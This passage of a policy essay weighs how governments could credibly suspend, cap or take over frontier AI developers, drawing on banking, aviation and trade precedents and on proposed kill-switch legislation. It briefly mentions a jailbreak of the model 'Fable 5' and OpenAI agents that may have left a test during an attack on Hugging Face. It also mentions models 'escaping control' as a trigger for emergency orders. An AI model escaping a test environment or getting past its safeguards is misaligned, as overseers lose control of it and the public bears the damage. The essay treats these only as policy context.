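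### When other countries demand the punishment

An international agreement would add other governments to the audience. Suppose it required each member to suspend any domestic developer that broke a shared safety rule. A government that spared its national champion would risk losing trade, chips or the agreement itself. Let *T* be the damage the other members could do and *t* the chance that they would do it. The government now punishes when

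*B* + *t* × *T* > *C*

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a suspension would bring the government $40 billion in benefits but cost it $100 billion, so it would not act on its own. If there were a 50% chance that other members would impose $80 billion in losses on it for doing nothing, the left side would rise to $80 billion, still less than the cost. But the agreement could also reduce *C*. If China had to suspend its own developers for the same violations, the United States would have less reason to fear falling behind when it suspended one of its own. If that lowered the cost to $60 billion, the government would act. An agreement that binds the main rival could therefore achieve more than the threat of trade penalties alone.

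When Trump met Xi in September, the United States and China agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts, Condon reported. Sharing information would help each government learn about the other's accidents, but it would not require either to punish a company.

Governments have sometimes restricted their national champions after other countries acted first. On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the model's second fatal crash in less than five months. China grounded the plane the next day and the European Union the day after that. American officials initially said they had no basis for grounding it, but they did so on March 13. The American grounding lasted 20 months, and the episode cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. The officials cited new evidence about the crash, so foreign pressure may not have decided the matter. But the decision was easier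 because much of the world had already stopped using the plane.

Britain resisted international pressure to investigate BAE Systems, its largest arms company. Members of the OECD's anti-bribery convention promise not to let national economic interests or relations with another country influence their investigations. But in December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation of BAE's arms deals with Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism. The government cited national security, and Britain's highest court upheld the decision in 2008. Other members criticized Britain but could not penalize it under the convention. American prosecutors investigated BAE themselves, and in 2010 the company agreed to pay them $400 million.

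Governments could make the same excuse under an AI agreement, because nearly any frontier developer can be described as important to national security. Other members also depend on American models and military protection, which would weaken their threats against the United States. American prosecutors could punish BAE because it did a lot of business in the United States, but few foreign governments have that much power over OpenAI.

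If an AI company breaks a shared rule, its government can suspend the company and save the agreement. Agreements about governments' own weapons lack this advantage. When the United States concluded that Russia had built a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, it could not make Russia punish itself, and in 2019 it left the treaty. After a company's suspension, the other members would have to judge whether its government had not expected the violation or had secretly wanted it.

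They would also have to find out about violations. A government that must punish whatever it discovers has a reason not to look very hard, so *d* could fall as *q* rises. In the earlier example, suppose an agreement raised the developer's estimate of the chance of suspension from 0.6 to 0.9, but weaker inspections cut the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.3. The threat would be more believable but less effective, because the expected loss would fall from $6 billion to $5.4 billion.

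## How could the threat be made believable without becoming arbitrary?

A government will usually spare a developer if punishing it would do more harm than good, and the developer can see this in advance. Lawmakers can make the threat more believable by making the sanction smaller, by moving the decision away from officials who would suffer politically for it, or by limiting the harm a closure would do to customers. But these changes also make it easier for officials to punish a company because they dislike it.

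### Smaller exclusions

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the U.S. House bill unveiled after the attack on Hugging Face, lists several steps short of a shutdown. It tells the Department of Homeland Security to consider requiring AI companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it or move customers to an earlier version. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from Lieu's office.

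The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could be narrower still, restricting only particular users or purposes, or applying only while a named safeguard was missing. Such an order could have barred the use of Fable 5 for security work in June until Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique, while leaving the model available for everything else. Officials could threaten to issue such orders without alarming every foreign customer.

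Harmful capabilities are hard to separate from useful ones, though. A model that can fix flaws in software can also find them, and the filter Anthropic added in June also blocked harmless programming requests. An order against one model also does not address dangers elsewhere in the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favors regulating the developer as a whole, because some risks, such as an insider sabotaging safety systems, are not properties of any model.

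A cap on compute for new training would affect the whole company and leave its existing services running, much as Wells Fargo's growth cap did. Like a ban on buying new chips, it would make the developer less competitive but wouldn't stop it from building a more dangerous model. *Certified Safe* reports that algorithms have improved about as quickly as training compute has grown, so after a year a capped developer might get about four times as much out of the same compute.

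### Suspension with conditions for return

Officials will suspend a model more readily if they know how the suspension will end. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have to set the conditions for ending it and describe a repair, if one could remove the danger. The developer could apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary of commerce would have to answer within 14 days. Anthropic, by contrast, had to bargain for its return in June. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* calls that outcome "a leash, not a pardon", and the Commerce Department can still restore the controls.

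Clear conditions for lifting a suspension can make the penalty too weak to deter violations. If a repair takes three days, a developer can skip the precaution and lose only three days of sales if officials catch it. A minimum suspension of two weeks would prevent this, but customers would go without the repaired model for 11 days after the danger had passed. The FRONTIER Act would not allow such a minimum, because the secretary would have to lift an order once the danger ended. Congress would need to authorize the extra days separately, as punishment for past conduct.

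### Automatic triggers

A law can also leave officials almost no choice. Since 1991, US regulators have normally had 90 days to put a bank into receivership once its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets. GAO found in 2011 that this had not prevented heavy losses, because a bank's capital often fell only after the bank was in serious trouble.

AI has no measure as standard as bank capital. The nearest substitute is the safety policies that developers write themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation group METR, found that these policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development or deployment if protections are inadequate. A law could make these policies binding, so that a developer automatically lost permission to release a model once it crossed a threshold without the promised protections. The developer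 would then have no official to lobby. But developers write the thresholds and run many of the tests, so they could raise the thresholds or test less thoroughly.

Automatic rules also tend to move discretion to an earlier stage. Prosecutors charged a shell company instead of Pfizer, and charged TD Bank under a law that did not trigger a hearing on its charter. An AI regulator could avoid revoking a license by recording a serious violation as a minor one. The FRONTIER Act makes revocation mandatory only for the assessors it licenses, whose closure would affect few people.

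### Permissions that expire

If a license lasts only six months, an official can't avoid a confrontation by doing nothing, because someone has to sign the renewal and take responsibility for it. The chip-based licenses that Petrie and others have designed would enforce this kind of expiry in hardware.

American law weakens this design. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), the general rule on federal licenses, a company that applies for renewal on time keeps its old license until the agency decides. The Indian Point 2 reactor, north of New York City, ran under this rule for about five years after its license was due to expire in 2013. Congress could exempt AI licenses from the rule, but a hostile official could then shut down a developer by not acting on its application.

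The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses a deadline. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the plan OpenAI published in June 2026 would not let the government's evaluator block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator was late. American drug law once had a similar weakness. The 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1962, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the agency's approval before a drug could go on sale.

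### An independent regulator

The secretary of commerce promotes American exports and, under the FRONTIER Act, would also decide whether to suspend an American model. A separate commission with fixed terms and its own budget would have less to lose from a suspension and more reason to protect its reputation for consistency. But its independence would depend on the president. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Hanson said the president had given no cause.

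In July 2026 the White House was reviewing a plan for an AI watchdog modeled on Finra, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokerage firms, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also compared his own plan to Finra. Claims Journal reported that the tests, the funding and the role of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were still unclear. Finra can expel a firm from the industry, but in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that it probably could not do so before the SEC could review the decision. A similar AI watchdog might also have to wait for a government agency to review its decision before it could shut down a developer.

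*Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests starting sooner, with a contract in which developers accept outside supervision while legislators write the law. It concedes that a developer required to stop work at great expense could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work abroad. Investors, insurers and cloud companies would therefore have to require developers to stay under supervision. A developer that withdrew would then lose funding, insurance and computing power without any government order. But Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and would lose money by enforcing that requirement against it.

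### Decisions by several countries

A government might punish its own national champion more readily if an outside body ordered it to. European Union subsidy law already works this way. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, one of the country's most important employers. Apple had paid the money into a blocked account by 2018, but Ireland and Apple fought the order until the EU's highest court upheld it in 2024. A joint AI authority could order a member government to suspend its own developer, but it would have to rule within weeks, while the model still mattered.

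The voting rule would be crucial because, if every member could veto a sanction, the developer's home government would do so. The World Trade Organization solved this problem by adopting rulings unless every member objected, including the country that won the case. The United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear a case. A powerful government could also disable an AI authority by blocking appointments.

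### Keeping the service running without the company

Smaller sanctions cost the government less mainly because they cost the developer less. A continuity plan is an advance arrangement for someone else to run a closed developer's services. It lowers the government's cost of punishing (*C*) without lowering the developer's loss (*L*), because the owners and managers still lose the business. Suppose a closure would cost the government $100 billion, and a plan could prevent $50 billion of that by keeping customers served. A government that expected $60 billion in benefits from the closure would act only if it had the plan.

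Britain has removed a train company this way. In 2021 the government said that the operator of the Southeastern railway, which carries commuters between Kent and London, had failed to declare more than £25 million that it should have returned to taxpayers. The government declined to extend the operator's contract, and on October 17 a state-owned company that it keeps ready for this purpose took over the same trains and staff. The handover was also easier because the old operator had leased its trains and run them on publicly owned track, so it had little to take away.

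Anthropic is more like that train operator than Google is, because Anthropic rents much of its compute while Google has its own data centers. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) proposes separating AI models from data centers by law, as one of several reforms for Congress to consider after a financial crash. As a side effect, this would make a developer easier to replace.

One of the most detailed plans for taking over an AI developer is New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, from a policy group. It would create a technology version of the FDIC, the agency that takes over failed banks, and would work as follows:

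1. A council of regulators designates companies whose services hospitals, banks or government agencies could not quickly replace.
2. If one of them becomes insolvent, the new agency seizes it, removes the management and keeps it running as a temporary "bridge entity".
3. The agency freezes the code, data and model weights, and can override any contract or company policy that requires their deletion.
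4. The company becomes a public research utility. Levies on the industry, including a tax on compute, pay for the process.

New Consensus argues that ordinary bankruptcy would go badly for an AI company. The trustee's job is to repay creditors, so a foreign government could end up buying the weights, or a data broker could buy customers' private conversations. In a liquidation, the service would stop.

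Ramzanali proposes turning idle data centers into a public cloud after a crash, without bailing out the companies. Schneier proposes nationalization in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. These plans respond to financial failure. Using them to punish a solvent developer would raise further problems, including compensation.

New Consensus points out that when a company fails, its shareholders have already lost everything. Anthropic's shareholders, by contrast, have more than $1 trillion at stake. The government can revoke a license without paying, but the Constitution requires just compensation if the government takes a company's property, including its model weights, for public use. The government could instead order the owners to sell, but they would keep the proceeds, and the most likely buyers would be rivals.

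A conservatorship, in which the government runs a company without buying it, might suit a developer with sound models and reckless managers. In September 2008, the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It replaced both chief executives, while the companies kept buying mortgages and shareholders kept their shares. Both companies were close to failure, but the law also allows a takeover when a company willfully defies a final regulatory order or conceals its records. No equivalent law exists for AI developers. The conservatorships were meant to be temporary but were still in place 17 years later, which is a poor precedent for a company whose products answer people's questions about politics.

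Funding a takeover may be less of an obstacle than it appears. Anthropic had about $70 billion of commitments due within a year, and at its third-quarter pace it would take in $68 billion over that year. If half its customers left during a takeover, the shortfall would be about $36 billion. The company's liquidity of $146.6 billion would cover that, provided lenders did not withdraw its credit line. A poorer developer would need the industry levy.

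Someone would also have to take custody of the weights. The U.S. House bill on kill switches would require a developer under an emergency order to preserve its weights and records and to warn users, but not to hand anything over. A continuity plan could have developers deposit an encrypted copy in advance, as software companies often do with source code. The key could be split among three parties so that any two could open the copy together. The developer then could not block access, and the government could not open the copy alone. Each extra copy would give thieves another target.

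The successor would also need the developer's contracts. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) warns that it is hard to determine what a bankrupt AI company owns, because its code may depend on licensed components and other companies' data and infrastructure. While a developer is in good standing, regulators could require its contracts to include transfer clauses that oblige cloud providers to serve a successor on the same terms.

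No contract can transfer the staff. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard, 2026), written by an engineer who used to work at one, argues that much of what makes a lab work is in its employees' heads and that a seized lab would be fragile. Schneier would pay researchers in line with the civil service and accepts that some would leave. A more modest plan would pay enough of them to stay for six months to a year. Running an existing model probably takes far fewer people than training the next one, and customers could move elsewhere in the meantime.

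If the model itself is dangerous, the plan has to replace the model. Some customers have prepared to switch suppliers. The software company GitLab's *AI Continuity Plan* sets out how it would do so if an AI vendor changed its terms in a way that broke GitLab's commitments. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and other financial firms to have exit strategies for important technology suppliers. But if thousands of customers all plan to move to the same two rivals, the rivals may not have the chips to serve them. Somebody would have to add up the plans and pay for spare capacity. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that no developer is likely to volunteer, because a company that prepares for failure bears a large cost while the benefit is spread thinly across everyone.

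Banks' experience suggests that written plans are not enough. After the 2008 crisis, Congress required large banks to write "living wills" explaining how they could fail in an orderly way. Yet nobody seemed to bother with them in the panic of March 2023 (Zhang, 2026). Fifteen large banks still had plans due in October 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), but in a January speech the Comptroller of the Currency questioned how well the plans work (OCC, 2026). In June the FDIC proposed raising the threshold below which banks are exempt from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets (Roland, 2026).

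The 2023 bank interventions worked because the agency had trained staff, ready money and the legal power to run a bank on Monday morning. An AI regulator would need equivalent resources and powers, and it would need to practice using them. It could require each developer to move a sample of customers to a fallback model once a year, and it could rehearse taking custody of the model weights.

### The case against the power

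The most serious objection is that a president could use exclusion to punish critics. Judge Lin found that the government had already done this to Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, warns that officials could go further and secretly demand changes to models' output about politics as a condition of release. The paper still accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June order may have been legitimate.

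Favoritism is a related danger, because delaying one frontier model benefits the few companies that compete with it. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested, or giving one political party early access before an election. The advocacy group ARI (2026) complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. Rozenshtein noted that Dario Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block models, also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

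Some critics oppose licensing altogether. When Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, called for an "FDA for AI", the newsletter that published *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argued against it, and the administration backed away from the idea. The article argues that the June order is worse, because a drug company at least knows the procedure, and predicts that unexplained orders will make developers delay new models. It also suggests that Anthropic may eventually benefit by offering the licensing system it wanted as a replacement for the controls. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public learned of the order from Anthropic instead of the government, and that nobody had expected it.

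Both of these critics want Congress to write clear rules, as do Rozenshtein and the Center for American Progress. The four disagree about how much those rules should let the government do. A law that allowed only emergency suspensions would satisfy more of them than one that required approval before every release.

Exclusion could also leave customers with fewer choices. Regulators sold most of the failed First Republic Bank to JPMorgan Chase, already the largest US bank, and New Consensus warns that selling a failed AI developer to a surviving giant would have the same effect. If one of three equal developers closed, each survivor's share could rise from a third to a half, which would make the survivors even harder to punish. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* says regulation should not lock today's industry structure into law. The warning is reasonable, though OpenAI is one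 of the companies that preserving this structure would protect.

A developer that fears closure may hide its problems. American aviation partly addresses this by letting a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA program within 10 days usually avoid a fine or suspension. An AI law could similarly protect a developer from punishment for an accident it reported promptly, while still letting the regulator stop any continuing danger. The U.S. House of Representatives bill on kill switches offers some of this protection by having the government consider voluntary disclosure when it sets a fine.

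### What would the safeguards have to say?

Published standards would address the Cato Institute's complaint that nobody could foresee the June order. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an emergency order only after a defined incident, such as a model escaping control or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have qualified. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify because the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and OpenAI was testing its agents at the time, though the government could argue that the agents had left the test. Congress should settle whether the exclusion covers such cases before passing the bill, since this is the kind of accident that prompted the legislation.

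The second protection is notice and a chance to correct the problem. Section 558(c) requires both before an agency withdraws a license, unless the violation was willful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. This section would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the company had no license that an agency could withdraw and Congress has exempted export control decisions from section 558 and from the usual federal law on judicial review. The FRONTIER Act would fill this gap with its own notice requirement, and a secretary who skipped notice because it would take too long would have to explain why in writing.

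An expert body should establish the facts. The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the secretary has already published methods for conducting such assessments. The secretary also appoints the department's AI security chief and can act without the chief's agreement. A better rule would have independent experts publish their findings and let the secretary overrule them only with written reasons. In June, such experts could have checked Anthropic's evidence that weaker models found the same software flaws.

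Under the FRONTIER Act, court review would mostly come after an order is final. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the order as arbitrary or unlawful, and would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit. A developer could bring constitutional claims sooner, during a provisional order, but only to challenge the law itself or the secretary's authority under it. That might not cover a claim that a particular order punished the developer's speech, which is the abuse critics fear most.

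The gap could also threaten the law itself. Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that restricting the release of a model's weights, or internet access to the model, would be a prior restraint, meaning a limit on speech before anyone hears it. Since 1965, the Supreme Court has required licensing systems for speech to provide a prompt decision by a judge.

### Speed against accuracy

The threat is more believable if sanctions are automatic than if they require a hearing, but automatic sanctions lead to more mistakes. Officials can catch mistakes in a hearing, but the delay gives a national champion time to find allies. Britain's finance minister was able to intervene for HSBC because American officials spent months deciding what to do.

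The earlier formula, in which complying saves a developer (*d* × *q* − *r*) × *L*, shows how close the choice can be. With made-up numbers and a suspension that costs the developer $20 billion (*L*):

| | Automatic suspension | Hearing first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection and proof (*d*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimated chance of action after proof (*q*) | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Chance of punishing a developer that complied (*r*) | 0.15 | 0.02 |
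| What the developer saves by complying | $6.5 billion | $5.6 billion |

The automatic rule deters more here. But if its error rate rose from 15% to 20%, the saving would fall to $5.5 billion and the hearing would be slightly better. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are probably not yet reliable enough to justify the automatic rule for anything longer than a brief suspension.

Acting first and holding the hearing soon afterward avoids much of the conflict. Both House bills do this, but in each the department that issued the order also decides the developer's first appeal. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a developer 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Department of Homeland Security five days to answer. If the department doesn't answer in that time, the request is treated as refused.

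Aviation law uses the same two deadlines, but a separate agency hears the appeal. When the Federal Aviation Administration revokes a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. The board has five days to decide whether there is an emergency, and can put the order on hold if there is not. It must decide the whole case within 60 days. Under a similar rule, a frontier developer could still lobby the White House during those 60 days, but its model would be offline if the reviewing agency agreed that the danger was urgent.
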